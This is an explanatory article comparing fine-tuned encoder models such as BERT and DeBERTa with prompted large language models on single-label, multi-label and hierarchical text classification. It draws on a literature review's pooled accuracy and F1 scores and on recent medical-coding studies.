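# Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models on text classification: which scores higher, and what that says about measuring progress

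## Text classification, trained encoders and prompted language models

Text classification is the task of assigning one or more labels from a fixed set to a text. Spam filters do it, as do systems that tag newspaper archives by subject or sort medical abstracts by disease. The set may have two labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or thousands. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on datasets with 2 to 5,661 classes.

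A developer who needs a text classifier can take a small pretrained encoder such as BERT and train it further on texts that people have labelled, or write a prompt for a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-3 and take the label from its answer. BERT comes in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. But the small trained models have often matched or beaten the large prompted ones at sorting texts into fixed categories. How much that result means depends on what information each model received and how the score counts mistakes.

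Suppose an online shop sorts its mail under the labels delivery, refund and fraud. A customer writes, "The box arrived on Tuesday but it was empty, and I want my money back." In a single-label task exactly one label applies, so the shop must choose between delivery and refund. In a multi-label task any number of labels may apply, from none to all of them, so the message can have both. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, an older survey, defines the two cases this way and adds that a multi-label problem splits into one yes-or-no problem per label.

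The shop's decision about empty boxes is a labelling convention, a rule that annotators used to assign a dataset's labels. The rule doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "refund", so a classifier can get it only from an instruction or from examples. Trained encoders and prompted language models receive quite different numbers of examples.

### How an encoder becomes a classifier

A transformer is a neural network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. An encoder is a transformer that uses the text both before and after each token to produce a representation of the whole text.

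Training starts with unlabeled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on either side. They usually replaced a chosen token with a blank, but because blanks never occur in the texts that the finished classifier has to handle, they replaced 10% of the chosen tokens with a random word and left another 10% unchanged. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document.

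Hiding words makes attention in both directions possible. A model that learns to predict every next word cannot use the words to the right, because they include the answer. A model that fills in blanks can use both sides, so in the shop's message the vector for "box" can include information from the word "empty" further along. Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had nearly the same architecture and size but attended only to the left. After fine-tuning, BERT averaged 79.6 across the tasks in the GLUE benchmark and GPT averaged 75.1. BERT's pretraining text also included Wikipedia, which GPT's did not, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

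Turning this general model into a classifier takes one small addition. BERT places a special token in front of every input, and the final vector for that token stands for the text as a whole. In the smaller BERT it has 768 numbers. The developer attaches a new output layer with 768 weights for each label, which for the shop's three labels comes to 2,304 new weights beside the 110 million that pretraining has already set. Multiplying the vector by a label's weights gives a score *s* for that label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

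p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here *K* is the number of labels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for delivery, refund and fraud become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the annotators marked the message as delivery, the loss is 0.41. If they marked it as refund, the loss is 1.41, and training shifts the weights to make refund more probable for messages like this one.

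Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model's weights on labelled examples of the task. In BERT's case it changes all the weights, including those from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each GLUE task, and anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a specialised chip. The finished classifier can give no answer outside its label set, and a new label means another round of training. (For multi-label tasks, developers usually replace the softmax with a separate probability for each label and assign every label above a threshold.)

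Two successors to BERT appear repeatedly in the comparisons. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on over 160GB of text instead of 16GB. They also dropped the passage-order task and chose new tokens to mask each time a text was reused. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, gave each token separate vectors for its content and its position, and added its absolute position in the text only just before the output.

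### How a large language model classifies

Here, an LLM is a large model that is trained to predict the next token and answers in text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, contrasts this left-to-right training with BERT's, in which the model predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Researchers call an LLM of this kind a decoder, as opposed to an encoder, because each token can attend only to what comes before it. Because a decoder can continue any text, it can classify text without a new layer or further training.

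To classify text with a prompted language model, the user writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the labels, then adds the text. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, tested prompts with three levels of detail. The plainest was an instruction to pick one of the given categories for the text. The second named the task as classification, and the most specific also described the material, for instance as news or as a tweet. The user may also add demonstrations, or labelled examples, to the prompt. In-context learning means doing a task from such instructions or examples without changing the model's weights. It is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot when it contains a small number. Some papers call the single-example case one-shot.

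A prompted language model produces text, so researchers need a way to turn its output into a label. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) chose the permitted answer that the model rated most probable. They also gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. Edwards and Camacho-Collados let the model write freely and checked whether its output matched one of the label names. If the match must be exact, "refund request" is marked wrong when the label is "refund", so part of an LLM's error rate can come from the format of its answers.

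The two approaches get very different amounts of information about the task. In the datasets that Edwards and Camacho-Collados used, the fine-tuned models had between 517 and 143,614 training texts, while the prompted models had no labelled texts or one per label. For the 20-topic version of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, the prompted models had at most 20 examples and the fine-tuned models had 9,857. Thousands of labelled messages would show an encoder many times what the shop does with empty boxes. A prompted LLM has to rely on its general sense of the words unless the prompt states the rule or a demonstration covers it.

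A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, but the model may already have been trained on the task. Many LLMs have had extra training on written instructions paired with their expected outputs. Edwards and Camacho-Collados analysed two of their test datasets, IMDB film reviews and AG News, separately because one of their models, Flan-T5, had already been trained on them.

### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

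Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. It can hide a great deal when some labels are rare. Suppose that the shop tests a classifier on 100 messages, of which 70 concern delivery, 20 refunds and 10 fraud (the figures are invented, and the last three columns are percentages):

| True label | Messages | Predicted delivery | Predicted refund | Predicted fraud | Precision | Recall | F1 |
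|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 70 | 65 | 4 | 1 | 87.8 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| Refund | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Fraud | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 75.0 | 30.0 | 42.9 |

The classifier gets 65 + 16 + 3 = 84 messages right, for an accuracy of 84%. Precision for a label is the share of texts given that label that belong to it. The classifier marked four messages as fraud and three of them were, so its precision on fraud is 75%. Recall is the share of texts belonging to a label that the classifier finds. It found three of the ten frauds, so its recall on fraud is 30%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. On fraud it is 42.9%.

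To get one number for the whole test, researchers average in different ways. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores of the classes: (90.3 + 76.2 + 42.9) / 3 = 69.8. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions first. Each of the 16 mistakes counts once as a false alarm for the label chosen and once as a miss for the label that should have been there, so pooled precision and pooled recall are both 84 out of 100, and micro-F1 is 84.0. The same thing happens in every single-label task: micro-F1 equals accuracy, as Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves. (Tasks with several labels per document sometimes use a sample-based F1, averaged over documents.)

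The 14-point gap between the two scores comes mostly from the fraud class, which makes up a tenth of the messages but a third of the macro average. A classifier that labeled every message "delivery" would reach 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 27.5. The gap is smaller in a three-class example from Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), *Model validation in machine learning*, also with 100 items, where the micro-F1 is 80.0 and the macro-F1 is 75.7.

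Neither metric is simply better. Opitz complains that researchers often justify choosing macro-F1 only by saying that their classes are "imbalanced". He also shows that macro-F1 treats classes somewhat less equally than its users suppose, because it favours classifiers that predict each label about as often as it occurs. This has some bearing on comparisons between encoders and LLMs, because fine-tuned encoders can learn how common each label is from their training set, while a zero-shot prompt normally doesn't include that information.

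Two formulas share the name macro-F1. Some papers average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the shop's 100 messages, that formula gives 72.7 instead of 69.8 for the same predictions. Opitz notes that in extreme cases the two formulas can differ by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing macro-F1 scores across papers is therefore risky unless each paper gives its formula.

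### From BERT to GPT-3

Devlin and colleagues released BERT in October 2018, and it set records on eleven language tasks. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of nine datasets that mostly involve classifying sentences or pairs of sentences, compared with 72.8 for GPT. Each task used the same pretrained model, with a new output layer and separate fine-tuning. RoBERTa raised the GLUE score to 88.5 the following year. By then, the standard way to build a text classifier was to collect labelled examples and fine-tune an encoder.

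Brown and colleagues wanted to remove the main expense of fine-tuning, which was collecting labelled examples. They wrote in May 2020 that fine-tuning for a new task typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of these examples, while a person can often manage with a short instruction and a few cases. They tested GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations per task on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. It scored 71.8, while the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, scored 69.0. The best fine-tuned model of the time scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

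GPT-3 had passed a model from 2018 but was still 17 points short of the best fine-tuned model. It had shown that a single model could do passable work on a new task within minutes and with hardly any labelled data. Trained encoders kept improving. By January 2021, a DeBERTa model from He and colleagues had scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, just above the human baseline of 89.8. It had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

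Prompting spread anyway, and so did the belief that the largest models were now the best at every language task. Scherp and colleagues, whose review in its latest version covers methods published up to May 2026, describe that superiority as "often assumed". They considered it an open question whether a prompted LLM generally beats a smaller fine-tuned model, and looked for an answer in published scores.

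## A review that pools published scores on single-label tasks

Scherp and colleagues collected accuracy scores from many papers and put them into tables with a row for each method and a column for each dataset. The review grew out of a smaller comparison that Galke and Scherp (2021), in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, had made on the same five single-label datasets. The single-label table now has nearly sixty rows, more methods than one research group could easily train and test itself. (Other tables in the review cover tasks with several labels per document and tasks whose labels form a hierarchy.)

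### Which scores got in

Scores in one column are comparable only if they come from the same test, so Scherp and colleagues checked how each paper split the dataset into training and test texts, how many classes it kept, whether it altered the texts in a way that made the task easier, and which metric it reported. They excluded scores that failed these checks.

The checks matter because a dataset's name often covers several different tests. Galke and Scherp found a reported score of 96.5 on 20 Newsgroups, about nine points above what they got from BERT, but it covered only four of the twenty classes. Two decades earlier, *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* had ranked five versions of a Reuters news collection by difficulty, and the version with only ten categories was the easiest. In *Pushing The Limit of LLM Capacity for Text Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024)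 reported 94.27 on Movie Reviews, which would be the highest score in the column. They had trained on 8,662 reviews and tested on 2,000, while the usual split is 7,108 and 3,554, so Scherp and colleagues left the cell blank.

The reviewers also ran their own experiments to fill gaps. They trained two older kinds of classifier that work on word counts, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa, the larger BERT and several relatives. They trained each encoder for ten passes over the data and searched by hand for a good learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They repeated every run five times from different random starting points and reported the mean. The LLM scores in the single-label table all come from other papers, so the reviewers could tune the encoders but not the LLMs, which probably favours the encoders a little.

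### The five datasets

| Dataset | Texts | Training | Test | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | 11,314 | 7,532 | 20 | 551 |
| R8 | Reuters news articles | 5,485 | 2,189 | 8 | 119 |
| R52 | Reuters news articles | 6,532 | 2,568 | 52 | 126 |
| ohsumed | Medical abstracts, sorted by disease | 3,357 | 4,043 | 23 | 285 |
| Movie Reviews | Single sentences, positive or negative | 7,108 | 3,554 | 2 | 25 |

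R8 and R52 come from the same collection of 1987 newswire stories. Texts are classified by topic in four of the datasets and by opinion in Movie Reviews. The hardest dataset is ohsumed, which has more test abstracts than training abstracts and an average of only about 146 training abstracts per disease.

All scores in the single-label table are accuracies. Sharma, Agarwal and Kumar (2026) fine-tuned BERT on R52 in *G-Loss* and reported an accuracy of 96.3 and a macro-F1 of 84.4. An encoder with nearly perfect accuracy on R52 still makes many mistakes on the dataset's rare topics.

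### What the table contains

Here is a selection of the rows, as percentages of test texts with the right label:

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bag-of-words* | | | | | |
| Trigram SVM | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
| *Fine-tuned encoders* | | | | | |
| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.80 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 75.08 | 88.68 |
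| DeBERTa-base | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |
| AM-RoBERTa | 90.32 | 98.97 | 98.12 | 73.89 | 89.75 |
| *Graph networks* | | | | | |
| TextGCN | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
| MHGAT | 92.68 | 97.65 | 94.78 | 72.88 | 78.09 |
| ConTextING-RoBERTa | 85.00 | 98.13 | 96.40 | 72.53 | 89.43 |
| *LLMs* | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5, 16 random examples | – | 91.58 | 91.56 | – | 89.15 |
| GPT-3.5 with CARP and voting | – | 98.78 | 96.95 | – | 92.39 |
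| RGPT (seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models) | – | – | – | 77.41 | other split |

The trigram SVM is the kind of classifier people used before neural networks became standard. It counts words and three-word sequences, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF), and draws the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. "Base" marks the smaller version of an encoder. AM-RoBERTa is RoBERTa with two extra attention matrices, one for keywords and one for dependencies between terms. Its developers also preprocessed the texts in a special way, which may account for some of its lead.

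GPT-3.5 with 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt scored well below the encoders on news articles, trailing DeBERTa by almost seven points on R8 and five and a half on R52. On Movie Reviews it was within a point. The pattern makes sense, since a model trained on a great deal of English can recognize a hostile review, while the line between two Reuters topics depends partly on what the annotators decided in the 1980s.

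The review's caption incorrectly gives the number of examples in the GPT-3.5 prompts as 16 per class. The experiments come from *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used 16 examples for each text to be classified. Each R52 prompt therefore had no example for at least 36 of the 52 topics.

### Where the LLM pipelines lead

An LLM pipeline, meaning a system that combines an LLM with other models or processing steps, scored higher than DeBERTa on three datasets. On Movie Reviews the best one scored 92.39 against DeBERTa's 89.98, a difference of 86 sentences out of 3,554. On ohsumed the scores were 77.41 and 75.94, a difference of 59 abstracts out of 4,043. On R8 the lead was about ten articles, but AM-RoBERTa scored slightly higher than both. On R52 plain RoBERTa beat the best LLM pipeline by about five articles. The review has no LLM score for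 20 Newsgroups.

The winning system on Movie Reviews used CARP, a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 to list clues and reason from them before it answers, and combined several answers by a weighted vote. To choose the 16 examples for each prompt, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the entire training set and picked the training texts closest to the one being classified. (The review's caption says a general-purpose sentence encoder did this, but the scores match the ones Sun and colleagues give for the version that used the fine-tuned RoBERTa.) That RoBERTa-large scored 91.16 on its own. Adding GPT-3.5 got another 44 sentences right and required several LLM calls per sentence. That is a real improvement, but building this system requires first training a classifier that is nearly as good.

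Sun and colleagues also list a score of 93.3 on Movie Reviews for a 2019 method that works on word vectors. The review by Scherp and colleagues does not include that method, so CARP ranks first only among the methods they pooled.

RGPT, which scored highest on ohsumed, is an ensemble of seven Llama 2 models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one after another. It beat a single DeBERTa by 1.47 points, but the two may never have been tested in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues list 75.94 for DeBERTa and 73.33 for another encoder, ERNIE 2.0. Both scores match the review's to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied from an earlier edition of the review.

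In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ohsumed with no examples, and it scored 55.20, more than 20 points below DeBERTa. The review has no row for this score, which would have helped fill an empty part of its table.

### Graph networks and word counts

Much of the review compares graph networks with the older methods they were supposed to replace. The results are relevant to LLMs too, because they show how a new method can look like an advance when nobody has trained the old one properly.

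Yao, Mao and Luo started the trend in 2019 with TextGCN. It turns a whole collection of texts into one network, with a node for every document and a node for every word. A link between a word and a document carries the word's TF-IDF weight. A link between two words depends on how often they appear near each other, measured by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ]

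Here p(i, j) is the share of 20-word windows that contain both words, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares that contain each. The value is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. The network then updates each node's vector twice, each time mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. After the second update, information from a labelled document can reach an unlabelled one through a word they share.

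The original set-up included the test documents, without their labels, in the network during training, which is known as transductive learning. This gives the model extra information, and anyone with a new batch of documents has to rebuild and retrain the network. Galke and Scherp compared published scores for both set-ups. On ohsumed, TextGCN scored 68.36 with the test documents in the network and 56.32 without them, and on 20 Newsgroups it fell from 86.34 to 80.88. Scherp and colleagues include only scores from the stricter, inductive set-up, because a deployed classifier has to handle texts it did not have during training.

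Galke and Scherp then tested WideMLP, a simple model that takes the set of words in a text, ignores their order, and passes it through a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. With the test documents withheld, WideMLP beat TextGCN on all five datasets, by 7.6 points on ohsumed. Logistic regression, which is simpler still, beat TextGCN on four of the five. The trigram SVM in the later review scored 69.30 on ohsumed, higher than TextGCN scored even with the test documents in its network.

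Galke and Scherp also searched the literature for BERT scores on these five datasets and found none, so they fine-tuned BERT themselves. It beat every inductive graph network in their comparison on four datasets, and on R8 it was 0.12 points short of the best one. On 20 Newsgroups, two transductive networks scored slightly higher than BERT. BERT's lead was largest on Movie Reviews, at about eight points, and word order seems to explain much of it. TextGCN and the bag-of-words models discard word order, so they can't tell what a "not" applies to. When Galke and Scherp switched off the part of BERT that records each word's position, its accuracy fell from 86.61 to 80.35 on Movie Reviews but only from 98.03 to 97.39 on R8, probably because a text about grain prices, for example, is recognisable from its vocabulary alone. Even without word order, BERT stayed 3.6 points ahead of WideMLP on Movie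 Reviews, so its pretraining must have helped as well.

Newer graph methods often contain an encoder. ConTextING-RoBERTa, for example, joins a graph network to RoBERTa. The paper that introduced it reported higher scores than plain RoBERTa on all five datasets. Against the RoBERTa that Scherp and colleagues tuned more carefully, it scores higher only on Movie Reviews. Most of the graph's apparent gain came from comparing the method with a less carefully tuned RoBERTa.

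The exception is MHGAT, which has the highest score in the table on 20 Newsgroups. Its 92.68 is five points above DeBERTa, but it scores almost twelve points below DeBERTa on Movie Reviews. Scherp and colleagues could not check the result because they found no source code and could not reach the researchers.

They explain the generally poor showing of graphs by noting that converting a text into a graph cannot add information that the text did not contain. But no processing step adds information, including the layers of BERT. A good representation can still make the information easier to use, so the scores are better evidence than this argument.

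New papers on graph methods still use the same five datasets. *ModTGCN* (2026) follows TextGCN's splits and lists TextGCN's ohsumed score as 68.36, which it gets when the test documents are included in the graph. Sharma and colleagues use a graph only during training, to push texts with similar meanings towards the same label. Their method raised BERT's score from 85.64 to 86.63 on Movie Reviews and from 97.57 to 97.91 on R8. Galke and Scherp's ordinary BERT had already reached 86.61 and 98.03 on those datasets. Sharma and colleagues held back a tenth of the training texts for tuning, which may have lowered their scores slightly, but their improvement is about as large as the difference between the two groups' BERT baselines.

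### How far the pooled scores can be trusted

Pooling published scores is a good way to expose weak baselines. The ConTextING paper, read alone, gives the impression that a graph network beats RoBERTa, but another group's RoBERTa score corrects this. The table also refutes the general claim that a large prompted model beats a small trained one, since GPT-3.5 with random examples scored below DeBERTa in all three columns where GPT-3.5 has a score.

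It is much worse at ranking methods that are close together. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* already warned that comparisons are reliable only when the same author runs the experiments under controlled conditions. The review contains a good illustration. Its score for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on ohsumed, 68.02, comes from a 2024 paper by Li, Liu and colleagues. In that paper BERT-base got 65.71, so Llama won by 2.3 points. In the pooled table BERT-base has Galke and Scherp's 71.46, and Llama loses by 3.4. Perhaps Li and colleagues trained their BERT badly, but perhaps Llama would also have gained from more careful tuning, and the table gives no way to tell. (Published BERT scores on ohsumed differ by more than ten points between papers.)

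The datasets also limit what the scores can show. On R8, the trigram SVM and DeBERTa differ by only 24 articles out of 2,189, and most of the stronger methods score between them. All five datasets are in English, and texts this old may well have been in an LLM's training data, which the reviewers acknowledge.

The main limitation is that the LLM rows are out of date. The review covers methods published up to May 2026, but no prompted model in its single-label table is newer than GPT-3.5, and most of the fine-tuned LLMs are versions of Llama 2. Some newer results can't be added because they use a different metric. For example, *Text2Graph* (Sarcinelli and Marcacini, 2025) used Llama 3.1 to label the test sets of R8, R52 and ohsumed without examples, but it reported macro-F1 scores in a chart, and these can't be converted to accuracy. The table is therefore strong evidence about models from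 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't show how current LLMs would do on these tests.

### Why the encoders did well

Scherp and colleagues attribute the encoders' strength partly to attention in both directions, which they consider important for classification and which most LLMs lack. They also contrast discriminative models, which learn directly to tell the classes apart, with generative models, which learn to produce text and classify as a by-product.

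Both ideas are plausible, but the review did not test them. Besides attention direction and training objective, DeBERTa and GPT-3.5 differ in size, pretraining text and number of labelled examples. DeBERTa had 3,357 labelled abstracts for ohsumed and 7,108 labelled sentences for Movie Reviews, while GPT-3.5 had 16 examples at a time. The difference in labelled examples alone could produce gaps like the ones on R8 and R52.

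Scherp and colleagues cite studies that disagree about whether context on both sides of a token matters for classification. They credit one with showing that it does. In another, researchers removed the left-to-right restriction on attention from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on datasets with label hierarchies, but it still scored below BERT-base.

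## Tasks with several labels per document

In a multi-label task, a classifier has to predict how many labels a text needs as well as which ones. For example, a library may file one economics paper under five subjects and another under two.

### One yes-or-no decision per label

Softmax suits such tasks badly because its probabilities must add up to one. A message that is clearly about both delivery and a refund can't get more than 50% for each. A multi-label encoder instead passes each label's score *s* through its own sigmoid function:

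p(k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−s(k))]

A high probability for one label no longer lowers the probabilities of the others. In training, each label has its own loss, which is −log p(k) if label k applies to the text and −log(1 − p(k)) if it doesn't.

Suppose the shop's encoder scores the message about the empty box at 1.2 for delivery, −0.6 for refund and −2 for fraud. The sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities of 77%, 35% and 12%. The message gets each label whose probability is above the developer's threshold. At the common threshold of 50%, it gets only the delivery label. At 20%, it also gets the refund label.

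The choice of threshold matters most for rare labels. If a label applies to only a handful of training texts out of thousands, the model learns to give it a low probability for almost every text, and with a threshold of 0.5 it may never predict that label. Scherp and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 on their bag-of-words network and confirmed an earlier finding that a lower value, such as 0.2, can work better when some labels are much more common than others. They chose 0.5 for BERT and its relatives.

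They report sample-based F1, which scores each document separately and then averages the scores over all documents. For one document, it is twice the number of correct labels assigned, divided by the number of labels assigned plus the number of true labels. The true labels of the shop's message are delivery and refund, so the threshold alone moves its score a long way:

| Threshold | Labels assigned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
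|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | delivery | 100 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 0.2 | delivery, refund | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | delivery, refund, fraud | 66.7 | 100 | 80 |

Scherp and colleagues chose this measure because people who index documents, for example in libraries, handle them one at a time. But a label that applies to three documents in ten thousand hardly affects the average, so a model can miss rare labels without lowering its score much.

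### The review's multi-label scores

The bag-of-words network in this table is the WideMLP from the single-label comparison, with TF-IDF weights. All scores are sample-based F1, as percentages.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Labels per text | Bag-of-words network | BERT-base | DeBERTa-base | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-21578 | News articles | 90 | 1.2 | 88.15 | 92.21 | 91.24 | 92.72 |
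| RCV1-V2 | News articles | 103 | 3.2 | 81.51 | 88.16 | 88.45 | 89.13 |
| EconBiz | Economics papers | 5,661 | 4.4 | 45.38 | 42.08 | 41.43 | 45.63 |
| Amazon-531 | Product reviews | 531 | 2.9 | 80.32 | 86.69 | 89.21 | 88.93 |
| DBPedia-298 | Wikipedia articles | 298 | 3.0 | 94.91 | 97.66 | 97.65 | 97.68 |
| NYT | Newspaper articles | 166 | 7.6 | 75.58 | 79.11 | 79.95 | 80.79 |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 28 | 1.2 | 40.07 | 54.18 | 56.51 | 55.01 |

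T5 has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that normally writes an answer, but Scherp and colleagues gave it an output layer with sigmoids, like BERT's. It scores highest on four of the seven datasets. DeBERTa leads on Amazon-531 and GoEmotions, and the larger BERT beats T5 by a hundredth of a point on DBPedia-298.

On EconBiz, unlike the other datasets, a bag-of-words network, which ignores word order, beat BERT by more than three points. The larger BERT scored only 33.62, far below the smaller one. Scherp and colleagues suspect that a model trained from scratch can adapt more easily than a pretrained one to thousands of very unevenly distributed labels. The threshold may also have contributed, since BERT used 0.5, while T5 used 0.2 and the bag-of-words network probably did too. But BART, another encoder-decoder model with a threshold of 0.2, scored only 31.60, so the threshold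 can't explain everything. On GoEmotions, where word order matters more, the bag-of-words network scored 14 points below BERT.

The table contains no LLMs, because the LLM studies that Scherp and colleagues found for these comparisons used single-label datasets.

### What makes the task harder for a prompted model

A prompt for EconBiz would need 5,661 label names, compared with two for Movie Reviews, and the list would be many times longer than a paper's title or abstract. The model then writes labels until it ends the list itself, so the developer can't lower a threshold to get more of them. Unless the prompt includes it, the model also has no information on whether the annotators usually assigned one label or eight.

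Researchers have tested T5-base both with an output layer and by having it write out the label names, which gives some idea of how much the form of the answer matters. On the NYT articles, it reached a micro-F1 of 79.06 with the output layer and 46.71 when it wrote the names. On RCV1-V2, the two scores were 87.41 and 84.90. On Web of Science, a collection of scientific papers with exactly two labels each, writing the names did better, at 82.03 against 79.21. Writing seems to hurt most where texts have many labels and the number varies. The scores for written labels come from a different paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

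An alternative to the list is to ask a separate question for each label. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 24 labels covering the emotions and tone of Polish texts. The model answers yes or no, and the software stores the processed instructions and text so that each further question adds little computation. On labels without training examples, this worked better than a single structured answer covering all 24, and the model without fine-tuning did best. After fine-tuning, the two formats did about equally well on the labels in the training data. The method needs more computation as the number of labels grows, and EconBiz would take 5,661 questions per paper.

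### Label hierarchies

The labels in some collections form a tree, with broad subjects near the root and narrow ones at the ends of the branches. Researchers usually add all the broader labels to the correct answer, so an article about cricket also counts as an article about sport. The review's table for these datasets does include LLMs, and it gives micro-F1 and macro-F1:

| Method | RCV1-V2 micro | RCV1-V2 macro | Web of Science micro | Web of Science macro |
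|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words network | 80.45 | 53.27 | 72.25 | 59.85 |
| BERT-base | 86.38 | 67.89 | 86.19 | 80.23 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.38 | 68.60 | 86.35 | 80.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 51.35 | 32.20 | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B with retrieved examples | – | – | 81.12 | 73.72 |

On RCV1-V2, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36 micro-F1 points below RoBERTa and 29 below the bag-of-words network. The gap was much smaller on Web of Science, where Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored five points below BERT with similar labelled papers retrieved and added to its prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given no examples, which probably explains much of the difference. The fixed number of labels per paper on Web of Science may also have helped.

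GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna both date from 2023, so their scores are poor evidence of what an LLM can do in late 2026. More recently, *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) compared three ways of prompting through a hierarchy: asking for the narrowest label directly, asking for the whole path at once, and working down the tree step by step. Adding examples consistently improved accuracy, but asking for the whole path became much more expensive as the hierarchy got deeper, because the prompt had to hold more labels.

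### Tests of newer models

Most of the recent comparisons come from medical coding. Hospitals attach codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each patient's record for billing and statistics, and the current US version has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares PLM-ICD, a trained RoBERTa-based system, with several prompted LLMs on hospital discharge summaries. With the full set of codes, PLM-ICD reached a micro-F1 of 59.7 and the best prompted model reached 5.7. With only the 50 most common codes, the scores were 68.1 and 18.2.

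The prompted model's mistakes on the 50 common codes were mostly omissions. Its precision was 52.8%, but its recall was only 11%. Adjusting PLM-ICD's threshold on validation data can raise either precision or recall while lowering the other. Here PLM-ICD's precision and recall were almost equal, at 68.0% and 68.1%.

The best prompted model was Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about large models. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on assigning codes for medical procedures. The model's F1 was 19.3 when it was only prompted and 73.6 after fine-tuning, so size alone clearly wasn't enough for it to learn the codes. The training and test notes were both synthetic, which probably makes the fine-tuned score higher than it would be on real records.

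The gap nearly disappears on rare codes, where all the models score low. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) compares models on rare diagnosis codes, using 10,400 hospital admissions for training. The best encoder had a macro-F1 of 8.2, against 7.6 for MedGemma, a medical LLM with 27 billion parameters and no training on the task, and 5.0 for Qwen3 with 8 billion. The researchers also trained an LLM for the task, and it beat the encoder at every size they tried. This LLM found the right category of disease far more often than the exact code the hospital's coder had chosen. One of three training runs of PubMedBERT, an encoder, ended with 96.6% recall and 2.7% precision, which means it was assigning almost every code to almost every patient.

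Knowing how many labels to assign is evidently only part of the difficulty for LLMs. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 open LLMs with up to 15 billion parameters on two multi-label tasks in Maltese, one with news articles and one with European Union laws. They ranked the labels by the probability the LLM gave each one, then took as many from the top as the annotators had assigned, a number that a classifier doesn't normally have. Even so, the best zero-shot macro-F1 was 36.1 on the news articles and 18.5 on the laws. BERTu, a 126-million-parameter encoder pretrained on Maltese, got 58.3 and 67.1 after fine-tuning.

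Many of the LLMs had been trained on little or no Maltese, and the laws were often too long to fit in full, so these gaps are probably larger than they would be in English. But mT5, a multilingual relative of T5 that writes its labels as text, scored only 31.2 after training on the same 17,521 laws, while a multilingual BERT with an output layer scored 60.7. Micallef and Borg suggest that the task may be poorly suited to models that generate text.

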